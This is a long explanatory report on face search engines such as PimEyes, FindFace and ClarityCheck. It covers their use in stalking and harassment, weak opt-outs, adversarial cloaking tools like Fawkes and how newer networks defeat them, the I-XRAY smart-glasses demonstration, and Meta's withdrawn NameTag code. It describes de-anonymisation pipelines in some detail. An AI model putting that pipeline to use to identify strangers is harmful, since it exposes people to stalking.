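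PimEyes could enforce its rule that users search only for their own faces much better than it does. It could ask each new user for a live selfie and run a search only if the uploaded face matches. This kind of verification is common, and PimEyes already has the software for it. Some people would cheat by holding up a picture or a video, and searches with childhood photos would often fail. Honest users would have to hand over another picture of themselves, but the company already asks for identity documents from people who want to be removed from its results. Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy scholar at Cornell University, called it "absurd" to rely on a tick box without asking searchers for the same proof.

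In October 2023 PimEyes added a separate safeguard for children, software that estimates the age of an uploaded face and blocks searches for minors. Such software can tell a toddler from an adult, but it can't reliably tell a girl of 17 from a woman of 19, so the company must either let some teenagers through or turn away some adults. FaceCheck.ID claims that its model is trained not to index children's faces at all. If this works, it protects children better, because a picture that isn't in the index can't come up in anyone's search. Parents could test either safeguard by searching for their own children, but they would have to upload the children's photos.

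PimEyes said it offered no services in Illinois and had taken all possible technical measures to block data connected with the state's residents. The prosecutor's staff nevertheless used the site from a computer and a phone in Illinois. A site can fairly easily block visitors from one place if they don't disguise their location, and Gobronidze said in 2022 that he had blocked users in Russia. Excluding photos of a state's residents is much harder, because a face doesn't show which state the person lives in.

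### Who is responsible for a search

Gobronidze argues that responsibility lies with the user. "We're just a tool provider," he told the Times, adding that anyone who searched for another person without permission would be breaking European privacy law. He also says that the pictures are already public, and that governments and big companies would use face recognition to control people if nobody else had it.

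PimEyes can help people protect themselves. One of the Times journalists found that a photographer was advertising his business with a picture of her crying after a marriage proposal, and could now ask him to take it down. Cher Scarlett, a software engineer, found explicit photos of herself that she had not known were online. An ordinary reverse image search probably would not have found them, because it looks for copies of one picture, not other pictures of the same person. A technology executive told the Times that he used PimEyes to identify people who harassed him on Twitter under false names but with real photos, which is a kind of self-protection, though the company's rule forbids it.

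Ella Jakubowska of the privacy group European Digital Rights called PimEyes "stalkerware by design". Scarlett, whom Gobronidze might have cited as a success, thinks PimEyes should not exist. Other critics point out that people can avoid some online tracking with an ad blocker but cannot easily change their faces. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, warns in *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026) that such services make everyone in a public place recognisable to any third party.

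The comparison with a toolmaker seems weak. InsightFace cannot see what a householder does with a downloaded model, but PimEyes runs every search on its own computers and receives the face before it returns a result. It is closer to a detective agency that asks clients to promise they are searching for pictures of themselves. The argument that the pictures were already public is stronger, since PimEyes did not publish them. But a face in the background of someone's holiday photo used to be hard to find, and PimEyes makes its money by making such faces easy to find.

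If PimEyes checked that users were searching for themselves, people like Scarlett would lose almost nothing. The check would block searches for other people, such as those meant to expose a harasser or stalk an ex-partner. Some of these uses may well be worth keeping, but Gobronidze can't easily argue for them while his own terms prohibit them all.

### What a searched person can do

The most lasting remedy is to have the picture removed from the page where it appears. The link in PimEyes's results then leads nowhere, and other search engines lose the picture too. But the website's owner may refuse or not reply. PimEyes sells help with these requests through its PROtect plans, which cost between $89.99 and $299.99 a month in 2022. Gobronidze said that PROtect brought in most of the company's revenue, so the company earns more when its search results frighten people. Scarlett, who paid for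 the most expensive plan, called the service "essentially extortion". Gobronidze disagreed, pointed to a free deletion tool that the site did not advertise prominently, and refunded her.

Anyone can also opt out for free by sending PimEyes a photo and a copy of an identity document. Scarlett did so and received confirmation in April 2022 that her results were gone. A month later the Times searched for her face, with her permission, and got more than 100 results, including the explicit ones.

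Gobronidze explained that an opt-out hides only the photos that are very similar to the submitted one at the time of the request. In effect, PimEyes runs a search with a high similarity threshold and hides every result above it. A photo from another decade or angle may score too low to be hidden, and the opt-out doesn't cover photos that the crawler finds later. If PimEyes lowered the threshold, it would also hide photos of other people who look like the person who opted out.

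To hide new pictures automatically, PimEyes would have to keep a face template of everyone who had opted out and compare each new face with it. Slashdot's *PimEyes 'Made a Public Rolodex of Our Faces'. Should You Opt Out?* quotes a 2024 article in which the chief executive said that PimEyes does not retain what people submit. If so, the company cannot recognise them later, which is consistent with its advice that people may need to opt out again with more photos. To stay hidden, a person must either let the company keep a template permanently or repeat the request for as long as the site exists.

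Sending PimEyes an identity document to opt out carries its own risk. The Cook County State's Attorney found that PimEyes told people in its instructions to leave their name visible, but in its privacy policy to hide everything except the photo. The office recommends opting out but covering everything on the document except the face. It also suggests submitting a screenshot of a selfie instead of the original file, which may contain hidden details such as where it was taken.

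People have complained about PimEyes to regulators in Germany and Britain and gone to court in Illinois, with little result so far. The German complaint dates from July 2020. According to *No action taken against PimEyes*, a statement by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, the Hamburg data protection authority took more than five years to conclude that PimEyes had probably acted unlawfully. It then sent the company a letter and closed the case, because PimEyes appeared to be in Dubai and did not answer enquiries.

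### Cloaking a photo before posting it

Some researchers have tried to make photos useless to a face search engine before its crawler finds them. The best-known tool is Fawkes, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2020. It changes a photo's pixels slightly, so that the face looks nearly the same to a person but a neural network gives it an embedding close to somebody else's.

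Fawkes first picks another person, *T*, whose embeddings are far from the user's. It then looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x_T)\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{DSSIM}(x,\,x+\delta)<\rho$$

Here *x* is the user's photo, *x*ₜ is a photo of the other person, and Φ is the network that computes embeddings. DSSIM measures how different two images look, and ρ is the largest visible difference that Fawkes allows.

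If all of a woman's photos online are cloaked this way, the search engine stores her under embeddings that resemble other people's. A stranger's snapshot of her on a train is not cloaked, so its embedding is not close to the stored ones and the search does not find her. A single uncloaked picture on her employer's website would be enough for the search to identify her. Most people do not control every photo of themselves, and the searches for Times journalists mostly found pictures that other people had posted.

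Shan and colleagues reported complete protection against the commercial services they tested, including those of Microsoft and Amazon. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, a 2021 reply by Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, argued that such protection does not last. A user cloaks a photo once, against the networks that exist at the time, but the search company can keep the photo and compute its embeddings again when a better network appears. The old cloak may have no effect on the new network. The researchers found that newer networks recognized people despite cloaks made with Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey.

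A company that doesn't want to wait can use the cloaking program, which is public, to cloak thousands of photos of people it can already identify, then train a network to recognise them anyway. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that this also works. The user can then install an improved version of Fawkes, but it protects only future photos. Even if PimEyes really keeps no pictures, it has their addresses and can download them again.

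Later tools are faster and easier to use. *AdvCloak* (2023) tested cloaked pictures of 50 people on Microsoft's face service, and the average similarity score fell from 0.81 to 0.33. In a gallery of billions, a photo with that score would probably rank below photos of many other people. *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (2024) introduced Chameleon, which makes one reusable mask for each person. Applying the mask to a photo takes 0.0076 seconds, compared with about 105 seconds for Fawkes, so a phone could cloak every picture as it is posted. *Protego* (2025) handles faces at different angles, and *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) aims to protect a face using only one photo.

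None of these conveniences solves the problem that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues identified, since testing a cloak on today's networks cannot show whether it will work against next year's. Cloaking may still be worthwhile for someone who needs to stay hidden for a few months, but it is a poor choice for someone who would post a picture only because she believed the cloak would protect her permanently.

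### The ClarityCheck exposure

Lookup services also collect the photos that their users upload. In August 2026, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported that one of them, ClarityCheck, had left its collection exposed, although its website promised that searches were "private and secure". ClarityCheck offers to identify anyone in a photo. It denies using face recognition, according to *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (Arntz, 2026), and may instead look for copies of the same picture.

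Fowler found 9,042,977 image files, about 450 gigabytes, in online storage that required no password. Its address was in the public code of ClarityCheck's website. Many files were in folders named "faces" and "profiles", and the ones he sampled showed adults, teenagers and children. ClarityCheck told reporters that the files included duplicates and cropped or resized copies, so there are fewer people than files, perhaps far fewer, as Adlam explains in *ClarityCheck Left 9 Million Face-Image Files Exposed*.

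A second fault let anyone put a person's name into certain ClarityCheck web addresses and get back possible email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. The Next Web's *A “private and secure” face-search tool left 9 million photos exposed* notes that nobody has connected these details directly to the exposed photos.

ClarityCheck objected to the description "publicly exposed", saying that a visitor needed a specific address that search engines did not list. This defence is weak because the address was in the website's code. Arntz reports that Fowler had alerted the company earlier, but it closed the store only after the magazine WIRED got in touch in July. 9to5Mac's *ClarityCheck people-finder left millions of face photos exposed, likely without their knowledge* reports that the store had been open for several months, while The Next Web considers the length unknown. Fowler found no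 sign that criminals had copied the files, but he had no access logs to check.

Many of the people in those pictures had probably never heard of ClarityCheck, so they could not have known to ask for deletion. Somebody else had uploaded their faces, often apparently from dating profiles and screenshots. Fowler also saw files more than 14 days old, although the company said it kept uploads for only 14 days.

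PimEyes makes similar promises about the photos it receives, and users cannot check them. In one place on its home page it says it never stores uploads, and in another that it never stores them without permission. The second must be closer to the truth for anyone who sets an alert, because PimEyes cannot watch for a face without keeping at least its template. FaceSearch keeps a history of each user's searches and hosts uploaded photos on a network of servers designed to deliver files quickly, though this does not mean that the photos are publicly accessible. A leak from any such service could reveal both the faces and whom its customers had been looking for.

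## Stalking and harassment with face search

Forum users in Russia were harassing women with face search before PimEyes existed. They used FindFace, which the Moscow company NTechLab released in February 2016 and which matched photos to profiles on the social network VKontakte. Its developers said it was for making friends. According to Global Voices' *Facial Recognition Service Becomes a Weapon Against Russian Porn Actresses* (2016), it became popular after a software engineer described tracing two women who had asked him to take their picture on a St Petersburg street six years earlier. He had never been able to send it to them. In early April, the artist Egor Tsvetkov demonstrated a more invasive use by photographing strangers on the St Petersburg metro and finding their profiles.

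### FindFace and FindClone

On 9 April, three days after the press covered Tsvetkov's project, users of the anonymous forum Dvach began using FindFace to identify women who appeared in pornography or on Intimcity, a website that advertised prostitution. They wrote to the women's families and friends, and saved copies of the women's VKontakte pages in case the women deleted them. VKontakte quickly banned the group the users had set up there. FindFace's founder, Maxim Perlin, said he could not prevent such use but would help find the people responsible.

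The evidence for this campaign is good, because the participants organised it in public and Global Voices published screenshots, including a message to one woman's acquaintance. Newsweek also covered the story, but its article is not fully independent because it relied partly on examples that Global Voices had seen. Nobody seems to have counted the women targeted or followed up on what happened to them.

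Two years later NTechLab announced that it would withdraw the algorithm from public use, which gave the women perhaps a year's respite. AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters* reports that in February 2019 people discovered FindClone, a similar service that cost $5 a month in 2022, and Dvach users started again. They advised each other to pose as journalists and to contact the school friends of the women's children. That December, a member of an online forum for escorts warned the others that people were taking screenshots of their faces, finding their VKontakte profiles and writing to their relatives.

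FindClone subscribers also gave away unused searches. One offered his last 40 before they expired. People replied to posts like his with photos of teenagers, stills from sex tapes and a picture of a woman who "refused to hire me". When somebody asked for help finding the father who had left him ten years earlier, the subscriber answered "No thanks". A harasser on such a forum doesn't need his own account, and the payment record leads only to the subscriber who ran the search.

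Dvach users could also identify women without the tool. In 2020 they exposed the actresses in a pornographic film by the singer Till Lindemann, and AlgorithmWatch found no sign that they had used face recognition. A Russian feminist who received death threats for defending the actresses said that people who wanted to hurt such women could have identified them ten years earlier.

### PimEyes searches on 4chan and Telegram

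The same kind of exchange grew up around PimEyes. In a 2021 article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post reported that paying PimEyes subscribers on 4chan, an anonymous English-language forum, regularly offered to search for any face that others posted. Aaron DeVera, a security researcher, said that almost all the photos showed girls and young women. The photos came from social media and dating profiles, or had been taken secretly.

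In one thread from October 2020, where people used PimEyes to look for women, a user posted a collage titled "Complete Exposure" with a woman's name. It appeared to show her in the classroom where she taught, her driving licence, her school badge, her wedding announcement and the outside of her home, with the address. The Post could not establish whether PimEyes had found all the pictures, or whether they all showed the same woman. People don't usually publish their driving licences, so whoever made the collage probably had other sources as well. The woman, through her husband, declined to comment.

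Bots on the messaging app Telegram offered PimEyes searches to anyone who sent them a photo. Journalists at the German news site netzpolitik.org found that men used at least one of these bots mostly to find and stalk women. When they asked PimEyes's owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, about this in a 2022 interview, *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, he said that the bots were illegal and that the company had recently taken down five of them.

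Gobronidze also argued that stalkers would not pay about €370 a month for his most expensive plan, which then had around 150 users. Yet he had just banned 25 people from that plan for suspicious activity. Some of them may only have been sharing an account, since he treats a very high number of searches as a sign of sharing. But the forums and bots work by sharing accounts, which splits the price among many people.

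His other warning sign was a man who uploads pictures of ten different women in a day. That would catch someone who collects women's pictures but miss a man obsessed with one woman. He uploads only one face, so his searches look much like those of a customer monitoring her own pictures.

### Cher Scarlett's old photos

Cher Scarlett became a well-known critic of PimEyes after running searches herself in February 2022; no stalker was involved. Metz describes the searches in *She thought a dark moment in her past was forgotten*. Scarlett, who had founded the workers' movement #AppleToo while at Apple, first tried photos of her mother and daughter to see whether the site would confuse them with her. Then she uploaded photos of herself. The results included recent pictures, false matches with Britney Spears, and images from 2005, when she was 19 and, by her account, people in New York coerced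 her into sexual acts on camera. She searched again with a harmless-looking picture from that time and got dozens more.

Scarlett had used that surname only since 2018, so a search for her name would probably not have led to the photos, but a face search connected them to her. A stalker, an employer or a hostile colleague could have made the same connection for $30.

The results would have depended on the photo. When Metz searched with Scarlett's permission that May, a current picture gave 73 results. The $30 plan displayed two of them, neither explicit. The picture from 2005 brought up the abuse images. Scarlett had asked the websites to remove those images under US copyright law, but she did not own the copyright, and the websites ignored her.

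### Naming strangers on TikTok

In 2023 a TikTok account with 90,000 followers posted videos identifying strangers for entertainment, often set to Taylor Swift's music. Its owner chose people who had appeared in other viral videos or whom viewers suggested. According to 404 Media's *The End of Privacy is a Taylor Swift Fan TikTok Account*, the owner took a screenshot, cropped the face, ran it through face recognition software, and then revealed the person's full name, social media profiles and sometimes employer. Many of the videos showed the face search.

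One of the people named "felt a bit violated really". TikTok decided that the account had broken no rules because it believed the information was public, although an expert on content moderation pointed to the company's policy against exposing people's details. About a week after the story appeared, the account's dozens of videos were gone, and 404 Media thought the owner had probably deleted them. Publicity worked after TikTok's rules had failed, but most people can't get press coverage of their case.

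TikTok users also identify strangers without face search. In videos captioned "TikTok, do your thing", people post footage of someone they saw in public, usually because they found the person attractive, and ask viewers who it is. Gilbert, Wei and Kotut, in *TikTok, Do Your Thing*, examined 60 such videos and found that viewers had identified 19 people. People in viral videos would therefore still risk being identified if every face search engine shut down. But a face search can be done in private, without a large audience, and works for people whom no viewer would recognise.

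### What prosecutors have established

Criminal cases should be better evidence than forum posts, because police can examine a suspect's devices. But there seems to be no publicly known stalking prosecution from 2024 to 2026 in which the use of face search is established. One may exist, because court files are hard to search and a prosecutor can often prove stalking without showing how the stalker learned the victim's name.

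Many defendants did not need face search. A Chicago man received four years in prison for harassing six women who had ended relationships with him. He had searched one girlfriend's phone without her knowledge, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A naval officer stole his former girlfriend's identity, according to the department's *Naval Captain Sentenced to Prison for Cyberstalking and Identity Theft*. Another harasser used the public photos of an influencer with nearly 100,000 followers to make fake nude images of her, the department announced.

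Others broke into their victims' accounts. *California man pleads guilty to cyberstalking New York victims* (2026) describes a man who entered young women's social media accounts. James Florence, who was sentenced to nine years in July 2025, hacked his victims' accounts and used more than 60 of his own to impersonate and abuse them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The department's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* dates the start of his campaign against the main victim to January 2014, three years before PimEyes launched.

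Some stalkers who were strangers to their victims may have used face search. The Star's *Email stalker's 'monstrous' harassment of woman in the US* (2025) describes a man who pursued a woman for more than three years over selfies she had posted on Reddit at 17. He later emailed her academic mentor. He had somehow connected the selfies to her real life, perhaps through face search, but a username or an old post could have been enough.

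Komando (2026), in *On social media, he saw a woman he'd never met*, describes two arrests in August 2026. Police in Kent, Washington, said a man had seen a woman on social media and decided to stalk her. In Batavia, Illinois, officers arrested a man near a woman's home at night with burglary tools, and said he had seen her on social media and then researched her address. He could have used face search, but a social media profile often gives a name, and people-search sites sell addresses for as little as $0.95. Komando calls such cases a trend, but two arrests are weak evidence of one. The page is also sponsored by a company that removes people's details from people-search sites.

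### How common it is

Nobody appears to keep an official count of stalking and harassment cases involving face search. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has few details. Its entries on FindFace (*Incident 315*) and PimEyes (*Incident 109*) each list a single news report. Annotators of the PimEyes entry recorded a potential for harm and were unsure whether a rights violation had occurred.

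Gobronidze told netzpolitik.org that there were "zero cases" of crimes committed through PimEyes. He reasoned that the company would hand over information if the police asked for it, so he was counting police requests rather than crimes. Police would ask only if they suspected a face search, and a woman who finds a stranger outside her office rarely learns how he found her. The known cases come from people who boasted on forums or posted videos, and from one victim who happened to search for herself. A man who searches and tells nobody doesn't appear in this evidence, so there are surely more cases, but it is impossible to say how many.

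Stalking is common. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Attorneys’ Bulletin* (2016) cites a 2010 survey in which one in six American women and one in 19 men had ever been stalked in a way that made them fear harm. About two-thirds of the women named a current or former partner as the stalker, and more than three-quarters reported unwanted calls or texts, the most common tactic. The survey is too old to cover face search, but it shows that a lot of stalking requires only the victim's phone number.

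PimEyes had very few subscribers by comparison. Gobronidze recalled 86 in Germany in 2022, a country of more than 80 million people. Even if all of them had been stalkers, they would have accounted for very little of the stalking there. The number leaves out people who used bots, forums or rival sites, and it may have grown a great deal since.

Large groups also share abusive material without needing face search. AI Forensics' *Harassment as Infrastructure* (2026) found nearly 25,000 users in Telegram networks across Italy and Spain that spread intimate images without consent. The women were often identifiable from links members shared with the pictures.

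Face search is probably a small part of stalking today. It matters most to victims whose safety depends on strangers not knowing their names.

### Strangers and former partners

Brian Hile's case shows how much work it once took for a stranger to identify someone from photos. Hile lived in Michigan and had an online romance for about two years with someone he believed was a woman. When he learned he had been writing to a man in South Africa, he set out to find the woman in the photos. She lived near San Diego and had nothing to do with the deception. Someone had broken into her photo account years earlier, and her pictures had spread online. The U.S. Department of Justice's *San Diego Federal Jury Finds Michigan Man Guilty Of Interstate Stalking* describes how Hile searched chat rooms and gaming blogs until he identified her, then hacked her email. In August 2011 he travelled to California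 intending to kill her and her boyfriend. Police arrested him within miles of her home, with duct tape and zip ties.

A face search might have done the first part of that search in a few minutes, if any web page had shown both her face and her name. Hile was persistent enough to succeed without it. Face search makes more difference to people who would otherwise have given up, and there are presumably many more of them.

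Face search can also link two parts of a person's life that they have deliberately kept separate. An escort may use a working name and a dating app user may give only a first name, but both usually show their faces. A search can start from either part. One PimEyes user told The New York Times that he looked for the real identities of pornographic actresses and for explicit photos of his Facebook friends.

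A former partner usually knows the victim's name, workplace, friends and family, and may know her passwords. Face search adds little to that until she moves away or changes her name. Then he could learn where she has gone from a photo on her new employer's website, and a PimEyes alert could notify him when it appears. City cameras can locate her faster. Ordinary people cannot search them, but lawyer Olga Gnezdilova told AlgorithmWatch that Moscow police had used camera images to help abusive husbands find wives who had fled to the city. She said the husbands only had to report their wives missing.

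### Checking a date

The best argument for letting people search for others is that some strangers are dangerous or lying. FaceCheck.ID promises to help its customers avoid dating "a swindler, convict, or deadbeat". Leiden University's *Tinder match?* (2024) discusses people who use PimEyes to look up their matches on Tinder. PimEyes's terms forbid such searches, but the law professor Gerrit-Jan Zwenne, quoted there, thinks that private use of this kind is unlikely to be an immediate breach of European data protection law.

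Suppose a man on a dating app calls himself Mark and says he is an engineer in Leeds. If a face search finds the same face on a Toronto dentist's website, the profile is probably fake. An ordinary image search might miss the match if the website used a different photo. Someone about to send "Mark" money or meet him alone has a strong reason to run a face search.

A clean result is much weaker evidence. Most men who mistreat women have no mugshot online, and the search can miss one who does. A harmless man who falsely matches a sex offender's photo may never learn why his date cancelled. Nobody seems to have a good count of the frauds or assaults that such searches have prevented, so the evidence of benefit is at least as thin as the evidence of harm.

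The search also gives the user more information than she needs. She wants to know whether the man in the photos is the man writing to her, but the results also lead her to the real dentist, who has done nothing wrong. Most people would leave him alone, but Hile's victim was also someone whose photos an impostor had used. A man can use the same search to identify a woman who has told him only her first name, before she has decided whether to trust him with more.

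A dating app could detect many impostors without naming anyone by comparing each member's profile photos with a live selfie. Some apps already do this, and PimEyes could make the same check. It would not reveal a violent past or help people who meet elsewhere, but it would deal with the stolen photographs that made Hile's victim a target.

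## Smart glasses that can name strangers: I-XRAY and Meta's NameTag

In September 2024 two Harvard engineering students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, posted a video in which they greeted strangers as if they had met before. They wore camera glasses, and their software had looked up the strangers' names using video from the glasses. They called the system I-XRAY. Meta, which makes the glasses with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica, has since worked on its own face recognition feature, known inside the company as NameTag. Meta put the code for NameTag on users' phones and then removed it.

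### What I-XRAY combined

The students used an ordinary pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which can stream video to Instagram. Their software picked faces out of the stream and sent them to the face search engine PimEyes. A language model like the one behind ChatGPT then suggested a name and occupation based on the results. With the name, the system could find a home address, a phone number and relatives on a people-search site. *Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn’t hard* (The Star, 2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes the system.

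The language model was the newest part of the system. In *I-XRAY*, their account of the project, Nguyen and Ardayfio say it did the reading that PimEyes users have to do themselves, such as connecting a name in one article with another article. The whole search could then run while the wearer stood on a station platform.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the students' method "would work with any camera, phone or recording device". The search does work with images from any of these devices, but the glasses let the wearer film a woman's face while talking to her, without pointing a phone at her.

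### Tests on strangers

Kashif Hoda was waiting for a train near Harvard Square when Nguyen asked him for directions. A few minutes later Nguyen came back and asked Hoda if he was the person who worked on minority issues for Muslims in India. Hoda worked in biotechnology, but he had once written about marginalised communities there as a journalist. They shook hands, and Hoda caught his train. A month later a friend told him he was in a viral video.

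*Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* (Henkel and Kremer, 2024) describes another scene, in which Ardayfio greeted a woman by name and said he thought they had met through the Cambridge Community Foundation. "Oh, yeah," she said, smiling, and got up. This seems more worrying than learning her name alone, because a stranger who knows someone's name and one old affiliation can pass as a forgotten acquaintance, and most people are too polite to question him.

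The students told the Times that identification took a minute and a half and worked on about a third of the people they tried, though their video makes it look instant and reliable. They do not seem to have published how many people they tried or how often the system gave a wrong name. PC Gamer's *Harvard students make utterly dystopic smart glasses that can instantly dox anyone* reports that the system made mistakes even in the footage they chose to show.

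I-XRAY's success rate of one in three is much lower than that of PimEyes in the Times's trial, which found photos of all twelve journalists. But I-XRAY had more ways to fail, because it needed a usable video frame, a photo of the person online, a page that gave a name, and a language model that chose the right name from that page. If each step worked three times out of four, the whole chain would work about 32% of the time. Better software could improve the first and last steps, but it could not identify someone who had no named photo online.

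A one-in-three success rate would be enough for a swindler who doesn't care whom he approaches. A man who wants to identify one particular woman has worse odds, although he can try again with a better picture.

Context's *Are face-scanning smart glasses a problem or prophecy?* reports that the students thought a large company could cut the time to ten seconds if it controlled the camera feed and the database. Their forecast was plausible, since I-XRAY had to pass each picture between several services not designed to work together.

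### Why the students withheld the code

Nguyen and Ardayfio wrote that they had not built I-XRAY for misuse and would not release it. They meant the project to raise awareness, and they published instructions for opting out of PimEyes, FaceCheck.ID and the main people-search sites. They wrote the software in four days and spent a month deciding whether to post the video. Investors offered money to develop the glasses, but the students said they did not want to sell them.

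Withholding the code probably protected people only a little. The students chose not to name all the technologies in their document, but they named most of them in interviews, and a competent programmer could presumably repeat four days' work. Withholding the code did keep the system away from people who can't program, who make up most possible stalkers.

Ardayfio defended the video, which had over 20 million views, by saying that the possible bad actors are "several orders of magnitude" fewer than the people who now know that these tools exist (quoted by Henkel and Kremer). The comparison leaves out how much each person gains or loses. One stalker who learns about PimEyes can do serious harm, while other viewers are no safer unless they act on what they learned. Nobody seems to have counted how many viewers opted out.

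Opting out worked in one case. The students tried I-XRAY on the journalist Joseph Cox, who had opted out of PimEyes, and it failed to identify him. Cher Scarlett's results came back within a month of her opt-out, so this one success is weak evidence that opting out works. Some people also told the students that they could not remove themselves from FastPeopleSearch, the site that supplied the addresses.

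PimEyes blocked the students' accounts because they had searched for other people without consent. When a Harvard student asked whether the project was legal, Nguyen said it had broken some companies' terms but no law. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the Times that Massachusetts does not forbid identifying people with face recognition. The state does forbid recording people's conversations without consent, even in public.

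### NameTag from memo to removal

Meta had already built an early prototype of face recognition glasses and held it back over legal and ethical concerns. It returned to the idea in early 2025, a few years after closing Facebook's face recognition system. In May 2025 the news site UploadVR described a report in The Information about planned glasses with a "super sensing" mode that would let Meta's AI assistant run for hours and remind the wearer to pick up his keys. Meta was also exploring face recognition that could remind him of someone's name.

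An internal document from the same month became public in February 2026, when The New York Times reported on it. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* says that Meta intended to offer the feature to people attending a conference for the blind before releasing it to the general public, but the conference release did not happen. The document also recommended launching in a "dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to attack Meta would have "their resources focused on other concerns". Meta told the Times that it was "still thinking through options". In another statement, quoted in Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy*, it said that its competitors offered this type of product and "we do not".

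By then parts of NameTag were already on users' phones. On 4 June 2026 WIRED reported finding its code in the Meta AI app, the companion app for the glasses, which had been downloaded more than 50 million times. Meta had added core components in January. According to Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026), Meta renamed the feature "Connections" in a May version of the app, which invited users to "remember the people you met". Meta had not switched the feature on. It called the code "merely evidence" that it was exploring such features, and said it was "not building a central face database".

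The next day Meta released a version of the app without the code. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) reports that the version from the day of WIRED's article contained several code libraries named for face recognition and the new one contained none. Stone said the following Monday that the work was purely exploratory and that Meta had made no final decision. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta also denied the timing was related to the article. The dates make this denial hard to believe but do not disprove it.

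Meta kept working on related ideas. *Now Meta wants its glasses camera to be "always-on"* (O'Boyle, 2026) reported in July that the company wanted the camera to stay on all the time. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a Meta patent, published on 13 August, for a system that recognises who is in view, saves a clip whenever one of them does something, and edits the clips into a highlight reel. The patent's example is a dinner party. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent is evidence of interest rather than of a planned product.

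Meta announced new camera glasses and its first pair without a camera at its annual conference on 23 September. *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) does not list face recognition among the announcements.

### What the app's code could do

On the day of WIRED's article, the security researcher who writes as Buchodi published his own analysis of the Android app. He found three models, which the app had downloaded from Meta:

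| Model | Size | Task |
|---|---|---|
| SCRFD | 3.4 MB | Finds faces in an image |
| KPSAligner | 117 KB | Crops and aligns each face |
| SFace | 96 MB | Turns the face into an embedding of 2,048 numbers |

Meta's version of SFace is larger than the public one, which takes about 40 MB and produces 128 to 512 numbers per face. Meta's version produces 2,048. At four bytes per number, each of its embeddings occupies 8,192 bytes, so a gallery of 1,000 faces, with one embedding each, needs only about 8 MB.

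The app kept its gallery in a small database on the phone. One table listed people and another listed faces, each linked to a person. The app searched a separate index of embeddings by cosine similarity. If the new face was similar enough to a stored one, the app looked up the person's name and showed it in a notification.

Buchodi tested this by feeding a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault directly to the app's recognition code. With an empty gallery, the app found no match and saved the cropped face and its embedding as separate files in a folder called NameTagsPending. He then added one embedding to the gallery and ran the test again. This time the phone displayed "Person recognized" and "Recognized Michel Foucault", and the app saved nothing in the folder.

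The parts worked together, but Buchodi had started the process himself, and he cautioned that he could not show it was active for ordinary users. The user interface did not appear on his account, and the screen that should have opened from the notification was missing. A test with one face in the gallery also does not measure how often the app would confuse two people on a street.

He also could not show where the names would come from. The database was in a part of the app that Meta had designed to synchronise data between devices, so Meta could have filled it remotely, but he did not see Meta do so.

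Quintin and Alajaji (2026) report in *VICTORY*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, that EFF researchers confirmed the findings by inspecting the code without running it. Quintin and Alajaji describe the code as able to identify strangers in public, which goes a little further than the evidence. The app could name only people in its gallery, and nobody outside Meta knew who would be in it.

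The pending folder is the most troubling part of the design. Any face recognition system has to compute a stranger's embedding to check whether she is in the gallery, but it could delete the result if she isn't. This app kept her picture and embedding unencrypted, even after the phone restarted. The reason could be innocent, since an app that helps people "remember the people you met" has to store a new face until the wearer types in a name. But the same files would let the wearer, or Meta if it had access to them, identify her weeks later.

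### Why the gallery matters more than the glasses

Meta's engineers reportedly considered two galleries, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026). One would include only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's services, and the other could include strangers with a public account on a service such as Instagram. MacRumors reports that neither would let the wearer look up just anyone. I-XRAY searched the open web, so it could try to identify any stranger.

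The table compares these galleries with one the wearer builds. The last column is partly guesswork for the two Meta designs, because Meta has not published rules for either.

| Gallery | Whom the wearer could name | How to stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Faces the wearer adds | People whose names he already has | Ask the wearer |
| Connections on Meta's services | Friends and contacts | Disconnect from him |
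| Public accounts on Meta's services | Many strangers | Make the account private |
| The open web | Anyone with a findable photo and name | Opt out of each search engine or have the photos removed |

Suppose the man on the train wears the same glasses in every row. With either of the first two galleries, he learns nothing about the woman opposite him unless he already knows her. With the third, he may find her name, pictures and friends, and a way to message her. With the fourth, he may find her employer and, after one more search, her home. The results would be the same if he used a phone.

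A larger gallery also means more mistakes, especially if the camera is always on. If a wearer has 1,000 contacts and passes 1,000 strangers in a day, the glasses would make a million comparisons. At a false match rate of one in a million, they would give a stranger a contact's name about once a day. The strict setting in NIST's mugshot test allows about one false match in four billion comparisons. Even at that rate, searching 100 million public accounts would produce around 25 wrong names a day, and probably more with street images.

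The storage figures and the code on the phone suggest that Meta was building for the smaller gallery. The embeddings of 100 million people would take about 819 GB, more than most phones can hold, so a search of all public accounts would have to run on Meta's servers. That would require something very like the central face database that Meta said it was not building. Meta could get around the storage limit by sending each phone a selection of embeddings, such as those of friends of friends or people in the same city.

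The glasses make some difference because they let the wearer identify people mid-conversation, and an always-on camera would scan everyone he passed, while someone using a phone has to choose a target. But Meta can change the gallery of faces the glasses search without selling new hardware. A woman who accepts that her friends' glasses recognise her has no guarantee that a later update won't let strangers' glasses recognise her too.

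### The case for naming faces

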